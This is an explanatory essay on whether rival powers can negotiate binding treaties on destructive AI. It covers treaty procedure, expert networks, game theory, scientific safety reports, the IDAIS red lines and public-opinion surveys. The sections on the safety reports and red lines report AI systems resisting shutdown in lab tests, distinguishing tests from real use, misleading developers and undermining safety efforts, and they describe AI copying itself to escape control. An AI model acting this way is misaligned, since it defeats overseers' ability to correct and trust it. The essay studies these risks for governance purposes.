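# Can rival powers agree on binding rules for destructive AI when their values differ?

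## What the question means: binding rules, values and interests

Destructive AI is artificial intelligence that could cause mass harm. Diplomats have discussed limits on one form of it, weapons that choose their own targets, since 2014. The discussion has since spread to AI in nuclear forces, AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction and AI that its makers can no longer control. No treaty written for AI binds all four of the countries on which such limits most depend, the United States, China, Russia and India. These countries disagree about politics and rights and compete for power.

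Suppose scientists from China, India, Ukraine and the United States agree that governments should ban some kind of AI. For the ban to become law and take effect, governments must still agree to negotiate, settle a text, sign it, ratify it, and make their own armies, laboratories and companies obey it. The scientists control none of these steps. A government may refuse because it sees nothing wrong with that kind of AI, or because it expects to lose by giving it up, even though it agrees that the AI is dangerous.

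### Four kinds of destructive AI

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. A drone that circles over a road, picks out a vehicle resembling a tank and fires on it would count. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though no army has yet deployed them widely.

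AI in nuclear command means software in the chain between a warning sensor and a launch order. For example, a program might process radar and satellite data, report that missiles are on their way and recommend a counter-strike to a leader who has minutes to decide.

AI can also help people build weapons of mass destruction or mount large cyberattacks. The standard worry is that a chatbot could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, correcting mistakes that would otherwise end the attempt.

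Finally, a system may escape human control. It might copy itself to servers its developers do not know about and keep running after they try to shut it down.

A binding rule would have to work differently for each kind of destructive AI. Armed forces run nuclear command and autonomous weapons, so a government can comply largely by giving orders. Help with viruses or cyberattacks can come from general-purpose software that private companies sell, so a government needs laws that cover those companies. An AI system that escapes human control may harm the country that built it as badly as any other, which changes what that country gains by building it first.

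### Binding rules and political declarations

A binding rule is one that states accept as a legal obligation, normally by ratifying a treaty. A political declaration is a public promise by governments that creates no legal obligation. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a text is a treaty if it is in writing, international law governs it, and the parties, which must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, intend to create legal rights and duties. A document's name does not settle whether it is binding. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to show that they intend no obligation, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

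The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for treaties, largely by writing down what states already did. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Article 27 adds that a party cannot excuse a breach by citing its domestic law, though no world police force enforces either article.

### From a proposal to a law

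States have discussed autonomous weapons under the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), or CCW, which illustrates the steps well. Its 128 states parties include China, India, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The CCW restricts particular weapons through protocols, supplementary treaties that each party can accept or decline.

Negotiations begin with a mandate, a decision to open talks on a stated subject. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that any party to the convention may propose a protocol on a new category of weapon. The parties must then agree to take up the proposal. A decision passes only if no participating state objects, so one government out of 128 can prevent the talks from starting.

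If the parties grant a mandate, their delegations negotiate a text and adopt it, which fixes its wording. Adoption also requires consensus, although states can choose another rule. For an international conference, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets a default of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority picks another rule. If all 128 CCW parties voted, two thirds would be 86. The argument for consensus is that a weapons treaty has little point without the states that have the weapons, and the CCW's preamble calls for the "militarily significant States" in particular to join.

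Signature comes next. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing only obliges a state to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and that duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join. Ratification is the later, formal act by which a state accepts the treaty as binding law. Each country has its own procedure for approving ratification; in the United States, two thirds of the senators present must first approve. A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would undercut the treaty's purpose.

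A ratified treaty still has to enter into force. A CCW protocol does so six months after the twentieth state has accepted it. The protocols on blinding lasers (1995) and explosive remnants of war (2003) each entered into force a little under three years after adoption. If a treaty has no provision for entry into force, the default rule is much stricter and requires the consent of every state that negotiated it.

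Each government must then enforce the rules at home. A government that accepts a ban on a weapon has to rewrite its military orders and train its soldiers to follow them. For a ban on a kind of commercial AI, it would also need a statute, an agency with the technical staff to apply it, and penalties large enough to matter to a large company.

Under the consensus rule, one state can stop all the others at the mandate stage and again at adoption. Russia blocked a mandate for formal negotiations on autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). After adoption, an objecting state can usually only keep itself out, because a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it. Even that may undermine the treaty, because if only a handful of countries can build a weapon and one of them stays out, its rivals have a strong reason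 to stay out as well.

States that want a ban can leave a forum that requires consensus and negotiate elsewhere. The *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) lists conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington before the diplomatic conference in Dublin, which Ireland convened to adopt a binding ban. The United States, China, Russia and India have not joined the resulting ban.

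### Values and interests

A value disagreement is a difference over what is right or what counts as harm. If governments were negotiating a ban on AI that floods social media with political falsehoods, one that puts social stability first may want the ban to cover true stories that stir up unrest, while one that puts free speech first would see the broader ban as worse than the falsehoods. More inspectors or a longer timetable would not settle the dispute, because they disagree about what the rule is for.

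A conflict of interest arises when a rule would leave one state with less power, security or money, whatever its values. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel left open whether any future rules on autonomous weapons would be binding. Those three governments do not share a political creed, but they all make advanced weapons.

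Values and interests are hard to separate in practice. A government that cites social stability may be protecting its own hold on power, and a government that wants to keep a weapon will rarely give profit or advantage as its reason. Speeches are therefore weak evidence of motive. Comparing states that share values but differ in what they stand to lose provides better evidence. If the states with little to lose support a rule and those with much to lose resist it, interests are the more likely explanation.

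### What experts can change

The standard account of how experts affect agreements between states is *Introduction*, by the political scientist Peter M. Haas (1992), which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise relevant to policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem and what would reduce it, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. Scientists who all fear that AI may escape control, but disagree about what would cause that or what test would reveal it, meet only part of this definition, even if they sign a joint letter.

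The mechanism Haas described starts with uncertainty. A minister who does not understand a technical problem cannot tell where the country's interest lies. Experts either tell the minister what that interest is or explain the problem so that the minister can work it out. If ministers in several capitals listen to the same network of experts, their policies may converge, and the convergence can last if members of the network take up posts in ministries and international secretariats. Haas thought officials often seek such advice only when a crisis forces them to.

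He also acknowledged that the distribution of power among states still affects how much experts can achieve. Even technical decisions determine who gains and who loses, and when experts split into camps, politics tends to decide the outcome. In the same issue, G. John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict. Weapons are hardly such an area. However, Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, also in that issue, credited an American epistemic community with a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control internationally. That community consisted of several factions with common ground against shared rivals, so complete unity among experts does not seem necessary.

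The literature is a poor guide to how often experts succeed. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that the concept of epistemic communities had barely developed since 1992 and that most research looked at groups of scientists in single case studies. A single case can show how experts prevailed once, but not how many times they agreed and governments ignored them.

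### Agreement without shared reasons

States whose values differ may still be able to agree on a common rule. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. An incompletely theorised agreement between states would be a rule that the parties accept for different reasons. Three governments might accept the same ban on AI ordering a nuclear launch, one because it holds that only a human being may take such a decision, another because it fears a false alarm, and a third because its leader does not want to share the power.

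Sunstein was writing about law and liberal democracy, where courts decide new cases when people's different reasons for accepting a rule lead to different answers. States usually have no such court. The Vienna Convention requires them to read a treaty by the ordinary meaning of its words, in context and in the light of its "object and purpose", but parties with different reasons may well see different purposes. If the rule on nuclear launches doesn't mention software that only recommends a strike, the government worried about false alarms would want to cover it, while the one concerned with its leader's authority might not care. Agreements of this kind are probably safest where the rule is specific and the technology changes slowly, so the rapid change in AI makes them riskier.

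### Two games with numbers

Some conflicts of interest are also easier to resolve than others, and simple game theory shows the difference. Two states each choose whether to restrain themselves or race ahead with some destructive AI. The numbers are illustrations, not measurements, and a higher number means a better outcome for the state that is choosing.

| What a state does | Its payoff if the other restrains | Its payoff if the other races |
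|---|---|---|
| Restrains (either game) | 3 | 0 |
| Races, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |
| Races, in the assurance game | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two states each choose whether to race or restrain themselves. If the other state restrains itself, a state scores 5 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. If the other state races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race and score 1 each, although both would have scored 3 by restraining themselves. Trust does not help, because a state certain that the other would restrain itself would get the highest score by racing.

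In the assurance game, racing alone yields only 2, perhaps because the system is as dangerous to its builder as to anyone else. Let *p* be the probability that the other state restrains itself. Restraint then yields 3*p* on average, and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. The two are equal when *p* is one half, and restraint is better above that. At 60%, restraint yields 1.8 and racing yields 1.6. At 40%, the figures are 1.2 and 1.4, so a government this unsure of its rival races even though it would prefer that nobody did.

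Neither calculation depends on whether the two states have the same values. Two democracies with identical beliefs can be stuck in the prisoner's dilemma if each would gain enough by getting ahead, while a democracy and a dictatorship that despise each other can both hold back in the assurance game if each thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. Values can still matter indirectly, since a government may find it harder to believe the promises of a regime unlike its own.

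Much of the dispute about AI treaties is about these numbers. People who think shared danger is enough for cooperation believe that the payoff from racing alone is below 3. Those who think rival regimes cannot trust each other put *p* below one half, or believe that the payoff from racing alone is closer to 5. People who consider binding rules undesirable reject the value of 3 for mutual restraint, because they think it throws away useful technology or gives governments too much control over it. Experts can correct a government's mistaken estimate of its payoffs, for instance by showing that it could not control a system it hoped to exploit. But if racing alone really is worth 5, honest experts will have to report that too.

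In the assurance game, a treaty mainly has to give each side good grounds for expecting restraint from the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, it has to lower the payoff of 5 from a breach by making the breach likely to be detected and then heavily penalized. Both games also leave out the fact that real rivals meet again. Fear of retaliation next year can make restraint the better choice this year, even in the prisoner's dilemma.

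### Five questions for every case

The evidence comes from nine cases, ranging from the atomic talks of 1946 to the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons in November 2026. The same five questions apply to each.

1. What did the experts agree on, and did they come from both sides of the rivalry or from only one?
2. Did values or interests divide the governments?
3. Could the parties check on one another? Verification is the means by which one party to an agreement checks that another complies.
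4. Did a binding rule follow, and did the states that mattered most ratify it?
5. Did the rule hold? States can break a treaty in secret, and they can also leave it openly. A CCW party needs only to give a year's notice, although if it is at war when the year runs out, its obligations last at least until the war is over.

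## What experts from China, India, Ukraine and elsewhere have agreed on

Experts from rival countries have signed two kinds of document about AI: reports on what the technology can do and how it might cause harm, and joint statements proposing what governments should forbid. Indian and Ukrainian nominees have advised on the reports, but most of the people behind the best-known list of prohibitions work in China, North America and Britain.

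### The International AI Safety Report

At a summit on AI safety that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts.

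Each of the 30 countries invited to the Bletchley summit could name one person to an advisory panel, as could the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A British government notice from July 2025, *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members*, lists the panel's members and includes no nominee from Russia. China chose Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, India chose Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and Ukraine chose Oleksii Molchanovskyi, who chairs an expert committee on AI development there. The United States chose Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department.

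Panel members gave "technical feedback only" on a draft, which senior academics, companies and civil society groups also reviewed. A team of about 30 writers had full discretion over the content. A government that nominated a panel member, such as China's or Ukraine's, therefore took part in the review but did not necessarily accept the findings. The report does not endorse any policy. Panel members did agree to promote the findings in their own countries, which is roughly how Haas thought experts influence ministers.

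Bengio and colleagues reported that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. They could not tell whether attackers or defenders will gain more. They also found that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It remains hard to judge how far practical difficulties, such as getting the materials, still stop people from making them.

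The report was more reassuring about loss of control. It concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control and leave people with no clear way to regain it, though they were improving in relevant areas. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a developer might miss a dangerous ability before release. The report's evidence stops at December 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

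The report is about general-purpose AI and has no chapter on autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command, so the experts' agreement on facts does not cover the two kinds of destructive AI that armed forces control most directly.

The 2026 edition's list of nominating governments includes all of the original 30 countries except the United States. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department, which was named in the 2025 edition, did not respond to a request for comment, and it is unclear whether the United States objected to the content or to international agreements in general. Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley are still among the writers and advisers, so a country's experts can agree with foreign colleagues even when its government declines to sign.

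### The UN's scientific panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

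The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition this century. Her objection was about power and sovereignty, so it would apply even if the panel's science were flawless.

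The panel has two members from China, two from the United States, one from India and one from Russia, but none from Ukraine. Members serve in a personal capacity and include Ravindran, India's nominee to the other report. Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and noted that systems in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. It also warned that AI might let novices misuse biotechnology or mount cyberattacks. Ressa told reporters that the text was the minimum on which all 40 members agreed, but the report's disclaimer describes only a "broad consensus"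 in which no member has to endorse every point. The members wrote the report in about a month and a half. A comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release.

The panel makes no recommendations. Its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the chairs defended this at their press conference, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Bengio argued that mixing truth with preferences, such as values and wishes, distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the summaries of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, as an example. He said that making recommendations would politicise his own panel's work and weaken its evidence. Ressa added that the approach made the report usable in Washington and Beijing, although Washington had voted against appointing the panel.

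A reporter objected that the IPCC had spent its early decades explaining the science and that this hadn't worked. Bengio replied that governments would discuss policy in a separate UN dialogue, and that scientists could still campaign elsewhere. Separating science from policy makes sense where values differ, since a Chinese and an American scientist can agree on a test result without agreeing on censorship. But it also means that the panel's agreement doesn't require anyone to give anything up.

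Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but said that the Russian nominee kept close links with Russian state institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which could create a conflict of interest. Britain asked the members to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement. One member out of 40 can't dictate the findings, but a group that works towards broad agreement may well soften a passage to keep a member's support. Ressa said that the most contested findings took the most negotiation.

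### Agreement on what to research

A group of scientists has also agreed on which safety problems most need work. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts these problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening once systems are in use. Its planning committee came from universities and institutes in the United States, Canada, China and Singapore. Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) published a revised edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which includes research on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI and on secure facilities for testing it.

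Research priorities are fairly easy to agree on, because a government can support them without giving up a weapon or slowing a company. They could still matter for a treaty, because if states banned systems able to escape human control, inspectors would need a reliable test for that ability, and nobody has one yet.

### Red lines from Beijing to London

The main attempt by Chinese and Western scientists to agree on rules is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio founded it in 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley. Scientists and governance specialists have since met near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

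The Oxford meeting called for global coordination in general terms. The Beijing meeting went further, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five limits:

1. **Autonomous replication or improvement.** Unless humans expressly approve and help, no AI system should be capable of making copies of itself or upgrading itself. Building new systems that match or exceed its own abilities also counts.
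2. **Power seeking.** No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
3. **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
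5. **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely to cross the other four lines, or able to.

The statement also asked governments to register the largest AI models and training runs and to make access to world markets depend on meeting common standards.

Turning the five limits into law would take a lot of drafting. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" would need definitions, and probably numbers. The limits on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do, so a developer would have to show that its system cannot do these things, which is much harder than showing that it has not done them so far. Deception is especially hard to rule out, since a system good at misleading testers would pass the test.

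Participants in Venice tried to fill some of these gaps. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. A developer whose model exceeded a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The signatories also wanted research into how states could check each other's claims. Participants in Shanghai focused on deception and called for red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. They warned that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' safety efforts.

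The London statement, whose text appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), is narrower and more urgent. Its signatories predict that terrorists, criminals and individuals with few resources will gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and that biological misuse will follow soon after. They want governments and developers to set thresholds for cyber ability that trigger testing and delayed release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also ask for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, so that suppliers can catch attempts to buy what is needed to make a virus.

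Washington and Beijing would give up less by accepting a rule that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists than by accepting one that limits their own military hackers, and each would benefit if the other enforced it too. This makes the London proposals closer to the assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma. The proposals would also place few limits on the states' own weapons. It is unclear from the phrase "legal compact" whether the scientists meant a treaty between states or an arrangement between governments and companies.

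Existing AI systems may already be near or past some of the limits on the Beijing list. The London signatories write that some frontier systems can already carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. If so, the technology came close to the limit on cyberattacks, or crossed it, within about two years of the Beijing meeting. The Shanghai warning raises the same problem for the limit on deception. A treaty based on these limits might have to require developers to withdraw or restrict existing systems, which companies will resist more than a ban on something nobody has built.

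### Who signed, and who did not

About two dozen people signed the Beijing statement. Roughly half worked in China, including the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Most of the others worked in Canada, the United States or Britain. No signatory of the Oxford, Beijing or Venice statements is listed with an affiliation in India, Ukraine or Russia. The Beijing red lines are therefore good evidence that some leading Chinese and Western scientists agree, but they don't show whether Indian or Russian scientists do, and those countries' governments would matter to any treaty.

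The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run a wider appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which was launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures support it, including 15 Nobel or Turing laureates and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Yao, Zhang, Zeng, Russell and Bengio signed, as did the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law. The signatories ask governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026.

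The campaign does not endorse any particular red line. Its organisers offer examples, including bans on AI launching nuclear weapons and on killing without meaningful human control, but leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. The signatories have therefore agreed that there should be limits, but not what they should be. This is nearly the reverse of Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreement, in which people who disagree about principles settle on something particular. Leaving the limits undefined makes it easier to collect signatures, but a treaty would have to specify them. For the end of 2026, the organisers planned only for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing governments to launch them, either of which would provide only a mandate to negotiate.

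### Has any red line become law?

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also list precedents, which allow a rough comparison of the Beijing red lines with existing rules.

| Beijing red line | Nearest rule or precedent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | The Chinese and Western scientists' own statement | Adoption by a state or treaty |
| Power seeking | A principle from civil society groups that operators must shut down AI they cannot control | Adoption by a state or treaty |
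| Weapon development | The biological and chemical weapons conventions | A specific limit on AI systems that could help |
| Cyberattacks | Criminal laws against hacking | A ban on systems able to attack on their own |
| Deception | Companies' voluntary testing | Adoption by a state or treaty |

The organisers want to show that red lines are feasible, so they have good reason to cite any law that adopts one of the five. They cite none, which suggests that no major state or treaty has adopted one, though they may have missed a national statute. The red line on weapon development comes closest to existing law, since a government that made a biological weapon would break the Biological Weapons Convention whether or not it used AI. But the biological and chemical weapons conventions are decades older than the Beijing statement, so they didn't result from it, and neither was written with chatbot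 developers in mind.

Most of the legally binding precedents deal with other matters. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. The Council of Europe has a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. That promise is about destructive AI, but it is a political declaration and does not correspond to any of the five Beijing lines.

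Companies have done more than states, at least on paper. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how the companies will manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements. A requirement to manage a risk is weaker than a red line, because a developer can meet it by adding safeguards and still release the system.

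### Do expert networks prepare treaties?

The lack of laws after two and a half years is only weak evidence against the Beijing scientists, since treaties often take longer than that. Their supporters can argue that expert networks prepare definitions and tests that governments can use when a crisis makes them want a treaty. The Beijing statement credits scientific and government coordination during the Cold War with helping to avert nuclear catastrophe, a claim that can be checked against the history of the atomic talks. IDAIS also has some access to people in power, though private support from officials does not commit their government to anything. According to its organisers, participants presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines.

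Critics can reply that these networks select people who already agree, and their membership does overlap. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, co-founded IDAIS, helped plan the Singapore Consensus and signed the Global Call. Zhang and Russell have each taken part in four of the five. Six of the eight members of the Singapore planning committee had signed IDAIS statements. The five documents are therefore not five independent opinions. Some eminent researchers also disagree, including Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

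The objection applies more strongly to the statements on rules than to the reports on facts. People sign a statement because they support it, so the signatories are bound to agree. The International AI Safety Report includes sceptics among its writers and advisers, such as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who argue that AI is a normal technology and that talk of superintelligence is overblown. The UN Secretary-General, not Bengio, recommended the members of the UN panel. Agreement that includes sceptics and a Russian member is more convincing, although it covers fewer points.

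A more serious weakness may be that these experts lack access to the people who command armies. None of the government nominees on the July 2025 list came from a defence ministry or an armed force, and the Beijing red lines do not mention autonomous weapons or nuclear command. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* argues that efforts to set norms on cyberattacks will have limited impact while the main AI cyber powers are unwilling to accept meaningful constraints. Scientists can tell a general that an AI weapon is unreliable, but a general who thinks it works has little reason to give it up on their advice.

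Even outside the military, governments have different priorities from the experts, and can accept every finding about dangerous AI while still caring more about getting AI than about limiting it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before the UN's dialogue on AI in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack the skills and computers to use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. China's delegate had likewise urged the UN panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

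## How far values differ, and whether common rules need common values

The best-known attempt to measure how moral opinions about machines vary across the world is the Moral Machine, an online game launched in June 2016. In each round the brakes of a self-driving car fail, and the player decides whether it stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories and counted more than 2.3 million players.

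### A game about car accidents

A program randomly varied nine features of each scene: whether the victims were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether saving them meant swerving. Because of this random variation, the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature averaged over the others. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, so in a straight choice between a younger and an older group, players saved the younger one about three times in four.

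Players also strongly preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They had weaker preferences for saving women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. Nearly half a million players answered a survey about themselves. Men and women, rich and poor, and religious and secular players all leaned the same way on each feature, though not equally strongly.

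Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Players in the Eastern cluster favored the young much less strongly than the others did, and players in the Southern cluster favored humans over pets much less strongly. All three clusters favored people who crossed the road legally about equally. Players from individualistic cultures cared more about saving the larger number, and players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers.

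Most of these differences are in how much weight people give a consideration, not in whether they think it counts. Few people anywhere would object to a rule that cars must spare humans before pets, but people in most countries would argue over a rule setting how many pensioners' lives equal one child's. Experts can also disagree with the public. In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled that cars must not distinguish between people by age, which contradicts one of the strongest preferences in the data.

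Awad and colleagues warn that the players, who were volunteers, may not be representative of their countries' populations. The site was available in ten languages, including Chinese and Russian but not Hindi or Ukrainian. Players were also told exactly who would die, information that no soldier or weapon can have.

A bigger problem for weapons law is that players of the Moral Machine face no rival. They give up nothing by clicking, whereas a government that accepts a ban gives up a weapon its rival might keep. The game is some evidence of how far values differ among people with nothing at stake, but it can't show what governments would do when their interests are involved.

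### What the public wants

Surveys about regulation address the question more directly. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States in December 2025. They asked "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average answer was above the midpoint of 4 in every country.

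Respondents also chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied at either the national or the international level. Each respondent judged nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Proposals that aimed at safety were about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that aimed at innovation. This effect was roughly four times that of either the proposal's source or the level at which it applied.

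| Country | Average support for regulation | Safety or innovation? | National or international rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Leans towards safety, but short of statistical significance | National |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | No clear preference |
| India | 4.77 | Leans modestly towards safety | International |

Chinese and American respondents gave similar answers on whether AI needs rules. They were the two groups that did not favour international rules, while British, German, Indian, Brazilian and South African respondents did. In most countries, support for international rules was strongest on the questions about warfare. Even on these questions, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules and Americans were undecided.

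Values don't explain this pattern very well. Lundgren and Tallberg class Britain, Germany and the United States as liberal democracies and China as a closed autocracy, yet American opinion on this point is closer to Chinese opinion than British or German opinion is. China and the United States both lead in AI, and Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views reflect their country's competitive position, as they do in trade. This fits the idea that interests matter more than values, although two countries are weak evidence for it. Chinese respondents may also have been careful about what they told a pollster.

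The Indian figures need extra caution because the sample came from online panels and had far too few people with little education, and 53% of respondents failed a test of whether they were reading the questions. The overall findings barely changed when Lundgren and Tallberg excluded everyone who failed. They did not survey Ukraine.

The views of people in power may differ from these averages. Most diplomats and ministers have high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs. Respondents with all three advantages still preferred safety to innovation, but the effect was 8.5 percentage points smaller than among respondents with none.

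Other polls also show that the public is worried. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India and the United States but not China or Ukraine. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and rivalry between states (GZERO Media, 2026). *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered American voters. A majority preferred stricter rules even when warned that China might take the lead. However, Swartz works for the polling company, and people can more easily accept falling behind when answering a survey than during an arms race.

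### What American and Chinese institutions have written

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares what institutions in the two countries tell their own audiences about AI. By April 2024 the team had collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, most of them from 2023 or later. The government documents came from a database of digital policy and a report on AI safety in China. The others were company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. The team left out city and state rules, international declarations and think-tank reports.

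Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method they covered. Two of them then separately judged how far the two countries agreed on each topic, and settled any differences between their judgments by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if nearly all the passages agreed, "moderate" if they partly agreed but had important differences, and "weak" if they mostly diverged.

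| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous abilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability |

The two sides agreed more about what could go wrong than about what to do. Destructive AI falls mostly under "dangerous abilities". The overlap there was only moderate overall, though Siddiqui and colleagues found it "quite strong" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even on these weapons, the two sides framed the risk differently. A Chinese state-linked institute tested AI models for information on hazardous chemicals under the heading of "content security", alongside gambling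 and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order focused more on how much an AI system adds to what an attacker could already do with the internet.

This difference would matter in practice, because a model could pass a content test by refusing to print forbidden recipes and still help a patient novice solve one laboratory problem after another. Chinese officials may also be less settled on the issue than the overlap suggests, since a standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in 2024 but removed the mention from a later draft.

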